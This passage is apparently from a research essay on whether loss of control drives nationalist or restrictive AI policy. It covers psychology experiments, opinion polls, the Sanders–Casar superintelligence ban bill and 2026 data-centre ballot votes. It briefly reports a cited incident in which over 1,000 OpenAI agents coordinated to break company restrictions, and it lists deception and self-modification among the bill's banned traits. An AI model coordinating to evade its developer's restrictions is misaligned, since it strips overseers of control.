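Nationalist AI policy can mean three things. A government can race its rivals, which usually means helping domestic companies build AI faster and sparing them regulation. It can exclude foreign AI, for example by banning a Chinese chatbot from government phones. Or it can claim sovereign control over AI to restrict it, deciding what any company, domestic or foreign, may build or sell in the country.

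Racing and sovereign restriction are close to opposites. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use competition with China to argue against regulation at home. Senator Ted Cruz did so in 2025, when he argued for beating China through faster innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. Exclusion is compatible with both racing and restriction, since an American who wants to keep Chinese AI out may want American AI to speed up, slow down or carry on as it is. Support for one of these policies is therefore poor evidence of support for the others.

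### Turning to groups that can act

According to the theory, when people are reminded that they can't influence important parts of their lives, they want to feel in control again. They start to think of themselves less as individuals and more as members of a group, so that the group's power feels partly like their own. This only works if the group seems able to act, so they favour groups that have a shared goal and pursue it.

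*Striving for group agency* (Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker, 2015) tested whether people favour such groups. In the first experiment, 93 students in Germany wrote about an important situation in which they had either no control or full control. Each student then named four groups they belonged to: a task group, such as a work team; an intimate group, such as a family; a social category, such as a nation; and a loose association, such as people waiting at a bus stop. The table shows how strongly they identified with each on a four-point scale.

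| Kind of group | After recalling low control | After recalling high control |
|---|---|---|
| Task group | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| Intimate group | 3.74 | 3.83 |
| Social category | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| Loose association | 1.81 | 1.66 |

The difference was significant only for task groups, with a standardised effect of about 0.45. For social categories, the kind that includes nations, the averages were almost identical. On this evidence, people who feel powerless turn to their team or campaign group rather than their country. But the researchers point out that earlier experiments found stronger support for nations after reminders of powerlessness, when participants had only one group in mind. People may therefore turn to the nation mainly when they can't think of a better option.

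In the second experiment, 47 students rated how likely they would be to join small and large versions of organisations such as political parties and aid agencies. Reminders of low control seemed to make small groups more attractive to students who thought small groups were better at taking action. The reminders had no similar effect on students who thought large groups were better at taking action, which does not fit well with the idea that people seek control through something as large as a nation. The result is weak because its p-value was 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 8% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%.

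The third experiment gave clearer support. In it, 78 students listed things that made them feel either helpless or powerful, then looked at pictures of people doing things like painting or fishing and imagined starting a similar group. Students who had listed reasons to feel helpless found close-knit groups more attractive, by about 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, but only if they saw those groups as very able to act.

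All three experiments compared reminders of low control with reminders of high control and had no neutral group, so the high-control reminders might have made people less interested in groups, rather than the low-control reminders making them more interested. Stollberg and colleagues think this is unlikely because, in earlier research, people who wrote about a neutral topic, dental pain, responded like those reminded of high control.

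### Conforming to the group or wanting change

In their 2024 experiments, Stollberg and colleagues asked when reminders of helplessness make people follow their group's norms. They expected this to happen when the group wants change, because a group shows more clearly that it can act by changing things than by keeping them as they are.

German students read about three proposals for universities, on matters such as student mobility. Supposedly, 82% of German students backed one, while 40% to 50% backed each of the others. The researchers described the proposals to some students as changing current practice and to others as preserving it.

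In the first experiment, with 177 students, the predicted effect appeared only in a secondary analysis, among students who identified strongly with other German students. In the second, preregistered experiment, with 178 students, the effect was significant for willingness to act on a proposal (p = 0.03) but was not quite significant for attitudes towards it.

However, the second experiment can't show that students were conforming, because whenever the popular proposal called for change, the other two defended the status quo, and vice versa. The table gives the average willingness to act, on a seven-point scale, among students reminded of low control.

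| Proposal | Most German students back it | No clear majority backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes current practice | 4.51 | 4.40 |
| Preserves current practice | 3.89 | 3.89 |

These students preferred change by more than half a point, and their group's opinion made almost no difference. Because of how the researchers paired the proposals, their main test effectively measures whether reminders of low control increase the preference for change, whoever supports it. The researchers suggest that students who felt threatened may have treated the support of about half their group as a norm. A simpler explanation is that feeling powerless made students want something to change.

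Even this simpler finding would not predict what powerless people want done about AI. Forcing companies to stop building more powerful systems would be a change, but a campaigner could present it as keeping life as it is. A government that joins an AI race could likewise be changing course or continuing what it already does.

### Whether populist reasoning makes people feel in control

Populists see politics as a struggle between a pure people and a corrupt elite. Arguments that set the public against technology billionaires often take this form. In *The Control Motivation Function of Populist Attitudes*, Hoppe, Fritsche and Pauen (2025) proposed that populist thinking appeals to people because it makes them feel part of a powerful group, and so more in control themselves.

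In three experiments, a total of 733 participants argued against raising Germany's retirement age to 75. Half had to argue in a populist way, for example by claiming that a corrupt elite was ignoring the people's true interests. The other half had to present their position as one personal view among many. Participants then rated how much control they felt they had, including over the task and over their lives.

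In the first experiment (n = 126), felt control averaged 3.65 out of 5 after populist reasoning and 3.42 after the alternative. In the second (n = 211), the averages were 4.87 and 4.68 out of 7. Neither difference was significant in the preregistered comparisons, which did not adjust for how comfortable people felt with their assigned reasoning style. Both were significant after that adjustment.

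Adjusting for comfort is a problem because being assigned to argue in a populist way made people less comfortable. Comparing equally comfortable people therefore means comparing those who took unusually well to populist arguments with more typical members of the other group. People who adapt easily to an awkward task may feel more in control regardless of which style they were assigned.

The third experiment (n = 396) avoided this problem, since both groups were equally comfortable. Populist reasoning made people more confident that their slogans would persuade others, but it did not significantly raise felt control overall. Hoppe and colleagues had also reminded some participants of an event they could influence and others of one they could not, expecting populist reasoning to help most after a reminder of low control. Instead, the averages favored populist reasoning only after a reminder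 of high control, when felt control was 5.13 with it and 4.90 without it. After a reminder of low control, the averages were 5.01 and 5.04.

The reminders also had no measurable effect on how much control participants felt overall. The two groups rated their control over the events they recalled very differently, averaging 2.39 and 5.63 out of 7, yet felt equally in control by the end of the task. The researchers suggest that some people compensated for the reminder by exaggerating their control. Alternatively, recalling a powerless moment may do little to change how powerless people feel now, which would make it less clear what caused the effects in the 2015 and 2024 experiments.

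These experiments also tested the theory in reverse, by measuring whether populism makes people feel in control. The argument about AI depends on a lack of control making people more populist or nationalist.

### Whether the nation looks able to act on AI

None of these experiments mentioned AI, and the researchers recruited mainly on German campuses. The theory applies to AI policy only if people who feel powerless over AI believe their nation can do something about it.

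Many people who feel a loss of control may not turn to nationalist AI policy. In the British experiment on AI in government, the texts that described problems made people much more likely to agree that their country was losing control over important government decisions. A government that depends on software it doesn't understand is a poor example of a group that can act, so group-based control theory would predict that people turn away from the nation and towards a group that still seems effective, such as a union or a residents' association.

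The theory therefore predicts that people who feel personally powerless will become more attached to the nation if they trust the country to act, but not if they think the country has also lost control. Surveys often combine these two feelings of lost control, so researchers testing the theory would need to measure personal control and collective agency separately. They would then need to see whether support for nationalist policy is highest among people who are low on personal control and high on collective agency.

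### Fear of AI and support for military AI

A survey on military AI is more relevant. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. They rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

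Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found in *Beyond Killer Robots* that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, after controlling for the other attitudes and traits measured. Perceived benefits (0.45) and hawkish views about military force (0.17) were more strongly associated with support.

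The researchers suggest that people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may want their own armed forces to have it because they expect rival countries to use it. If this racing logic is right, alarming people about AI could increase support for building it. The researchers also suggest that a high risk rating may just mean that someone considers AI important.

The result could also arise from controlling for perceived benefits, since the figure of 0.10 comes from comparing people who see equal benefits in AI. If people who rated the risks one point higher typically rated the benefits 0.2 points lower, the relationship between risk and support without that control would be close to zero (0.10 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.01).

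Acquiescence bias may also have contributed. Jungherr and colleagues had also expected less support for military AI among people with more confidence in the international order, but found more, again by 0.10 per point. A tendency among respondents to give high ratings to everything would produce both unexpected results. Adjusting for perceived benefits should remove some of this bias, though perhaps not all.

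The survey also can't separate felt loss of control from other fears about AI. Only one of the four risk statements is about losing control over people's lives, while the others concern unemployment, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. The link between perceived risk and support was, if anything, stronger for the weapon that needs no human intervention, which would be surprising if people's main fear was losing control of AI. Someone can also want the army to use AI and still want strict limits on the companies that sell it to everyone else.

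### Whose technology it is

Where a technology comes from can affect whether people want to restrict it. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) ask why American populists attack foreign trade so much more than automation, which has probably eliminated more jobs. They argue that economic nationalists like tariffs because tariffs protect jobs and make the country more self-sufficient. Limits on automation may protect jobs too, but they harm an industry in which the United States leads, so economic nationalists are divided over restricting American machines and may prefer to compensate workers who lose their jobs.

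In autumn 2020, the researchers showed 3,154 Americans an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant. Depending on the version, the article blamed automation developed by American companies, automation developed in Europe and Asia, jobs moving abroad, or jobs moving to another American state. Participants then rated three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on imported cars, and rules limiting companies' ability to replace workers with automation. The researchers calculated what share of each person's total support went to each policy.

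When the article blamed American automation for the layoffs, limits on automation received about 28% of the support. This was the lowest share for any of the four articles, even though two of the others blamed something else. When the article blamed foreign automation, the share for limits was 2.3 percentage points higher and the share for unemployment benefits was 2.1 points lower, while total support hardly changed. The shift was small, but only 63% of participants could correctly identify the cause of the layoffs afterwards, so a clearer text might have had a larger effect.

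The proposed limits covered all automation, so people who learned that foreign machines had replaced American workers became more inclined to restrict American machines too. This fits sovereign restriction better than exclusion. It suggests that nationalism reduces support for restricting AI in countries that lead the field and increases it in countries that import AI. Chaudoin and Mangini expect this difference between countries but tested only the United States. Their results are averages over all participants, so they don't show that economic nationalists in particular caused the shift.

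The argument is consistent with the finding that Americans and Canadians prefer AI to offshoring, and with research on techno-nationalism, the tendency to judge technology by the country it comes from. *One Schema, Two Verdicts* argues that the same national feeling can make people reject foreign AI and support domestic AI. Social media discussions of a foreign AI agent contained stories of national victimhood, while those of a domestic agent contained stories of pride and breakthroughs. In a survey experiment, messages about a threat to the nation's technology made people feel less positive about the foreign system. The experiment measured how people felt, so it doesn't show whether they would support a ban on foreign AI.

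People may also dislike foreign AI without treating it differently in practice. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst had 403 Americans debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese (*The persuasive power of large language models*, 2026). Everyone talked to the same American model. Before the conversation, people had less trust in the supposedly Chinese chatbot's character, such as its honesty and goodwill, but just as much in its competence. The chatbot then changed people's minds just as much under either label. People with this kind of distrust might support excluding foreign AI in a poll but keep using a Chinese chatbot that works well.

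Learning that machines threaten jobs doesn't reliably make people more nationalist. In three studies, political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about likely job losses from automation, and their views on trade and immigration didn't change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). By contrast, Wu (2023) argues in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* that people who like technology but fear for jobs support policies against foreigners in response. In that research, according to another economist's summary, reactions on trade and immigration varied by party and canceled out on average, while demand to restrict companies' use of new technology rose.

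In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) gave 2,977 Americans an article about layoffs at a food company. Learning that automation was the cause did not change average support for tariffs, immigration limits or any other intervention. But when the article gave no cause, people who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them before supported tariffs and immigration limits more than others did. That difference disappeared when the article named automation. They may have blamed foreigners until they learned otherwise. If so, knowing that AI had taken a job would make people less nationalist, unless the AI was foreign.

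### Racing China or developing AI carefully

Most Americans favor caution over racing when pollsters make them choose, which is evidence against the idea that powerlessness makes many of them want to win an AI race. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In an earlier poll reported by TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the cautious approach.

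This is good evidence against the idea that most Americans want to race at any cost, but weaker evidence against nationalism. The careful option in the Fox poll mentions risks to the country, so a nationalist could easily choose it. Careful development is also much less restrictive than a pause, and an AI company could say it already develops AI carefully.

Many people value American leadership in AI when pollsters ask about it by itself. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that a majority considered it crucial. A lower share, 43% of 3,488 adults, told the Pew Research Center in June 2026 that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important.

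Voters can want both stricter AI rules and American leadership in AI. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. A majority also wanted to maintain America's lead and to slow China's AI development. Slowing China would let the United States be careful without falling behind, so people who want both safety and leadership have good reason to support it. An international agreement could have the same effect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that people on average prefer international to national rules.

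Comparing the Fox poll with Pew's June 2025 survey gives a rough check on whether people who feel less control are more likely to favour speed. In the Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to favour speed, and in the Pew survey, older people felt much less control over AI than younger people did. This would fit the idea that powerlessness leads people to support racing. But men were also more likely than women to favour speed, and Republicans more likely than Democrats, although felt control hardly differed by sex or party. Older voters may instead favour speed because they worry more about China.

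### What an experiment would need to measure

Randomising what people hear about an AI race is the best way to find out whether it changes their support for restriction. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment in which Americans read different messages about an arms race with China. Most of the messages had little effect, but one produced a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Such messages can therefore change opinion, but military investment is a different question from slowing AI, and the experiment did not test whether the messages had a different effect on people who felt powerless.

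No published experiment appears to have tested whether a message about racing China changes support for slowing, pausing or banning AI, or whether making people feel less in control of AI changes support for a nationalist AI policy. Small experiments on other subjects provide direct evidence for an earlier step, that threatened control makes groups that can act more appealing, but the one that compared several kinds of group found no effect for the kind that includes nations. There is also direct evidence that a technology's foreign origin makes people somewhat more willing to restrict it, but that effect doesn't depend on anyone feeling powerless.

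A better experiment would randomly vary whether people read that the public has a say over AI or has none, and whether they read that China is about to overtake the United States. Participants would then rate their support for a faster national AI programme, a ban on Chinese AI, and a pause that applied to American companies too. If lost control leads to nationalism, people who read that they had no say should support at least one of these policies more, and the message about China should affect which one. The researchers would also need to ask whether participants think their government could carry out each policy, since the theory predicts little effect on people who think it couldn't.

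## The proposal to pause AI and prohibit superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would pause work on the most powerful AI systems and permanently ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would bind American companies whether or not China joined in. Even if the bill does not pass, it shows that Sanders sees an audience for much tougher AI policy, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

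The sponsors present the bill as a response to loss of control, in both senses of the phrase. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions. This was a technical loss of control, at least for a while. Sanders also objected to who makes the decisions, saying that the people must determine the future and that it could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The speeches show what two politicians expect to move voters, which is weaker evidence than a direct measure of what moves them.

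### What the bill would do

The pause would start immediately and cover "advanced AI", which the bill's section-by-section summary defines by the amount of computation used to train a system. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate a model's training computation by multiplying its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of text fragments it learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters that learned from 17 trillion fragments would just cross the line, since 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 10²⁵. Because the threshold measures computation rather than capability, and companies can get a more capable model from the same computation as training methods improve, a fixed number would let through stronger systems each year.

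*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary of the ban, counts a system as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also counts any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Stan describes the first test as harder to meet in the bill text, which would require a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that chatbots already on sale match people across a broad range of tasks. That argument would be harder to make if the system had to beat them at most tasks.

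Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This may be the most far-reaching part of the bill, since probably no company could guarantee that its model never deceives anyone. The ban can also be read more mildly, because under the sponsors' summary officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, whereas superintelligence itself would have to be destroyed.

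A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce these rules, with advice from a board of experts. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The United States would also have to pursue international agreements against superintelligence.

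The pause has no fixed length. It would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Congress could also prolong it by withholding money. The public would have no direct say in when it ended, so people who support the bill because they feel shut out of decisions about AI might feel much the same afterwards.

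In a Senate speech on 1 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said he looked forward to working with colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in September, in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, could also veto it, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

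The main argument against the bill is that China would keep developing AI while American companies paused. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, so Trump could negotiate one on AI with China. But the pause would begin before any such treaty existed, and the comparison does little to justify that order. One could reply that the United States leads and could pause for a while without falling behind. How long depends on the size of the lead and how fast China could close it.

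The bill has also split people who worry about AI. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

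### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The demand for a pause predates the bill. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 1,000 people signed it early on, including Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the labs did not pause.

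In October 2025, the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement was narrower than the letter because it did not cover weaker systems, but much more demanding because the prohibition would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions make it a pause of unknown length, although the institute called it a prohibition.

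The statement and the Sanders–Casar bill give the public different roles. Under the statement, the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so nobody could approve it without a new act of Congress, but officials could end the pause on other advanced AI without showing that the public agreed. The statement therefore better suits people who mainly want a say, and the bill better suits those who mainly fear superintelligence.

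Some company leaders have also expressed conditional support for a pause or slowdown. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release about an earlier, separate bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said something similar about slowing down a month later. Such offers commit nobody to much until others accept, but they make a pause sound less eccentric to voters because the idea now also comes from the people voters are being asked to restrain.

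### Two answers in the same month

In April 2023, two American polls on the pause proposed in the open letter got different results. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause and citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but gave no opposing argument. It found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used wording it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

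The 18-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't measure only the signatories' effect, because the two polls had different samples as well as different questions. Only a survey experiment that randomly assigned the two wordings could separate these. Part of the gap may also come from people without a view. About a quarter of Rethink Priorities' respondents neither supported nor opposed a pause, and a list of impressive names could easily lead such people to agree.

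YouGov's 69% is a fair estimate of support for a pause when people have heard only from its advocates. It would be wrong to dismiss the gap between 51% and 69% as manipulation, because most people can't judge for themselves whether an AI system might cause a catastrophe, and deferring to people who build such systems is a sensible way to form an opinion. But YouGov's respondents heard from only one set of experts. In a real campaign over a pause, other experts and companies would argue against it.

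Even in Rethink Priorities' poll, which had the lower figure, about two-thirds of people who took a side supported a pause (51 out of 76).

### Slowing, pausing, stopping

Four more recent polls asked about different restrictions. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the first, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, later published its own poll, which Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported a poll on the Sanders–Casar bill in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). CBS News ran the fourth, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

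| Poll | Published or conducted | People asked | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Common Dreams | 10 September 2026 | US voters | The bill's pause and its ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| CBS News | 18 September 2026 | Americans | Slowing or stopping AI development | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
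| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligence | 58% opposed to it |

The institute's poll finished before its superintelligence statement came out, so the statement can't have influenced the answers. The question's condition, "until proven safe", probably did, because it includes a reason for the pause, and people who reject the pause may feel that they are accepting unsafe AI. The condition also leaves the length of the pause open. One respondent may have pictured a few months of testing and another a proof that scientists could never provide, but both count as supporters of the same policy.

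In the same survey, nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so at least a third of adults must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, since someone could want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But these people's support for a pause doesn't mean they reject the milder policy, and they might be satisfied with that alone.

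Common Dreams published the 68% figure for the bill 13 days before Sanders and Casar introduced it. Respondents were therefore judging an outline at most, without the computation threshold or the exact condition for ending the pause. The figure also combines the pause with the ban on superintelligence, so a voter who favored one but had doubts about the other would have had to decide which mattered more.

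Bryson Gillette's 2026 question was only about superintelligence. Mousicos reports that the firm defined this as AI that surpasses people in almost every field, including research, strategy and persuasion. Someone who opposes companies building it might let a government laboratory build it, or might disapprove and still not want a law. So the 58% shouldn't be reported as support for a ban, though a good share of it surely is. The definition is also rather alarming, because a machine that is better than anyone at strategy and persuasion sounds like a rival. People might react differently to one defined by its ability to find cures.

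In this poll, 61% also thought that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligence. Because the same people answered both questions, the poll comes close to measuring the most important link, between expecting a loss of control and opposing superintelligence. But the overlap could be anywhere from 19% to 58% of voters. At 58%, everyone who opposes superintelligence also expects humans to keep little or no control over it. If the overlap is only 19%, two-thirds of opponents expect humans to keep a fair amount of control and object for some other reason. Either way, the question measures whether people expect humans to lose technical control, not whether they feel powerless.

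CBS's finding is strong evidence against public support for banning AI as a whole. It fits with the 2024 election experiment, in which only 29% of people who had read nothing about campaigns wanted powerful AI stopped immediately. It does not contradict the other three findings, because a ban on superintelligence would not stop AI. Casar stressed that the bill would leave many AI systems alone, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A person can consistently want AI slowed and superintelligence prohibited while wanting no change to the chatbot on their phone.

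A pause is harder to classify because it stops AI development in the short run and slows it in the long run. Respondents choosing between slowing and stopping AI could count a pause as either. This may be why almost two-thirds of respondents can support a pause in one poll while stopping AI is unpopular in another, even if opinions haven't changed.

### The case that the majorities are real

The best argument for taking these majorities seriously is that polls by different pollsters and sponsors find them. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited, so it has an obvious interest in a high number. CBS, AP-NORC, Pew and YouGov have no such interest, and they all find that most Americans want AI slowed or think it is moving too fast. In YouGov's poll at the end of May 2026, majorities of every party and age group said AI was advancing too quickly. Independents had the lowest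 share of any party group, at 59%.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Supporting a pause follows from that concern, even though people might be wrong about the danger.

People still preferred caution when pollsters mentioned its drawbacks. Most voters in the Fox News poll that Balara reported chose careful development over a race with China, and most in Change Research's survey accepted some loss of competitiveness for stricter rules. These two questions are the most useful for answering the charge that voters haven't thought about trade-offs, because respondents had to consider one to answer.

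Agreement between polls is weaker evidence if their questions share a flaw. Polls with the same slant will agree with each other, and averaging them reduces chance error but not the slant. Acquiescence bias is one possible shared flaw, though it can't explain answers to questions like those from Fox and CBS, where people choose between options rather than agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

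### The case that they are soft

The two questions that mentioned a downside asked about a "careful approach" (Fox) and stricter rules (Change Research), not a pause. Someone could support both and still oppose a halt with no end date. A pause has other downsides, such as later medical treatments or lost investment, and respondents who haven't heard about them haven't really been asked to accept them. The Future of Life Institute's survey had sections on AI's benefits and risks, which may have prompted some people to weigh the two, but thinking about a benefit in general is different from learning that a pause would delay it by several years.

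Many people who want AI kept under human control also have goals that a pause could harm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll gave high priority to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. About eight in ten gave high priority to human control, so at least three in ten must have wanted both control and innovation. A pause would force these people to choose between the two, though the higher support for control suggests that most people would put it first.

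Milder policies get more support. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, more than any of these polls found for a pause or a ban. In the same release, Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Safety standards could address both worries. A ban on superintelligence is aimed mainly at the threat from AI itself, although the bill's provision on weapons also covers some harmful uses by people.

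Small amounts of information can also shift these opinions. In the 2024 experiment, a few sentences about fake campaign videos raised support for stopping AI by about nine points. An equally short text about cures lost to a pause, or about China taking the lead in AI, could presumably lower it. AI also ranks low among the issues voters say they care about, so many respondents may be forming their view of a pause only when asked. Opposition to a pause is likely to be as unsettled as support.

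The evidence that people generally want to slow AI is much stronger than the evidence that they support any particular way of doing it. They express this wish under nearly every question wording. Support for a pause ranges from about half to about seven in ten depending on what people hear first, and pollsters have barely asked how a pause would work in practice, including who would end it.

Support could also change once people associate a pause with a party. Most early survey questions were about an idea proposed by scientists and executives. Voters now hear Sanders, a senator on the left, argue for a pause and a Republican president argue against it. The president told the United Nations in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The issue does not yet divide clearly by party. Sanders attended a conference on AI that month alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser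 to Trump, and AP-NORC found that few Americans think either party handles AI better. If the issue becomes more partisan, Republicans who think AI is moving too fast may keep that opinion but turn against a pause because of who is asking for it.

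## The November 2026 votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans could vote on one kind of AI restriction, rather than just telling pollsters whether they would support it. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models and to provide social media, streaming and other internet services. The side opposed to data centres won 40 of the 41 votes.

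In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) classified the measures for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. The table combines some of the smaller categories.

| What the measure proposed | Number | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centres | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio | Approved |
| Partial ban, often only on large sites | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio | Approved |
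| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Advisory statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Advisory statement in favour of data centres | 7 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Permission for a particular site or project | 6 | Nevada, Ohio | Rejected |
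| Stricter review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Nine of the 41 were advisory, so their results are not binding. Bans were far more common than temporary pauses. Many of the partial bans apply to sites that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Meta's planned data centre in Piqua, Ohio, could use up to 1,400 megawatts, which is 56 times that threshold.

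*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that a yes vote would limit data centres in 28 of the measures and allow or support them in 13. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13, so a habit of voting yes or of voting no cannot explain the results.

Overall, 77% of voters sided against data centres (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). In Trenton, Ohio, voters passed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts by 80% to 20% (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

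### A vote on a vacant car plant

Janesville, Wisconsin, owns the site of a General Motors plant that operated from 1919 to 2008. In early 2026, its council was considering a proposal from the developer Viridian Partners to build an 800-megawatt data centre campus there, with 11 buildings and an estimated cost of $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia. Opponents organised under the name No Janesville Data Center and put forward a ballot measure to require the city to hold a referendum before approving any development of the site costing more than $450 million.

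Janesville's referendum limiting data centres passed with 63% of the vote, after the data centre project there had already collapsed. In *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, Schulz (2026) reports that Cathy Erdman, a volunteer who campaigned for the measure, said it would make the city's government more accountable, after many residents had felt that officials were slow to respond to their concerns. Business groups replied that the project site already needs $30 million of environmental clean-up, and that the uncertainty of a referendum could drive investors elsewhere.

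The business groups have a point, because a developer choosing between two towns has good reason to avoid the one where voters could cancel the project after months of planning. Their warning that such measures could also hold back housing is weaker in Janesville, because few housing projects cost close to $450 million. It is more plausible in nearby Port Washington, where voters decided in April to require referendums on special tax districts for developments costing more than $10 million.

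Janesville's measure allows data centres but gave residents a veto over expensive projects of any kind on the site. A $400 million data centre could go ahead without a referendum, while an $8 billion data centre or a $500 million car factory would need voters' approval. That veto makes this one of the clearest votes for control.

### The town that voted the other way

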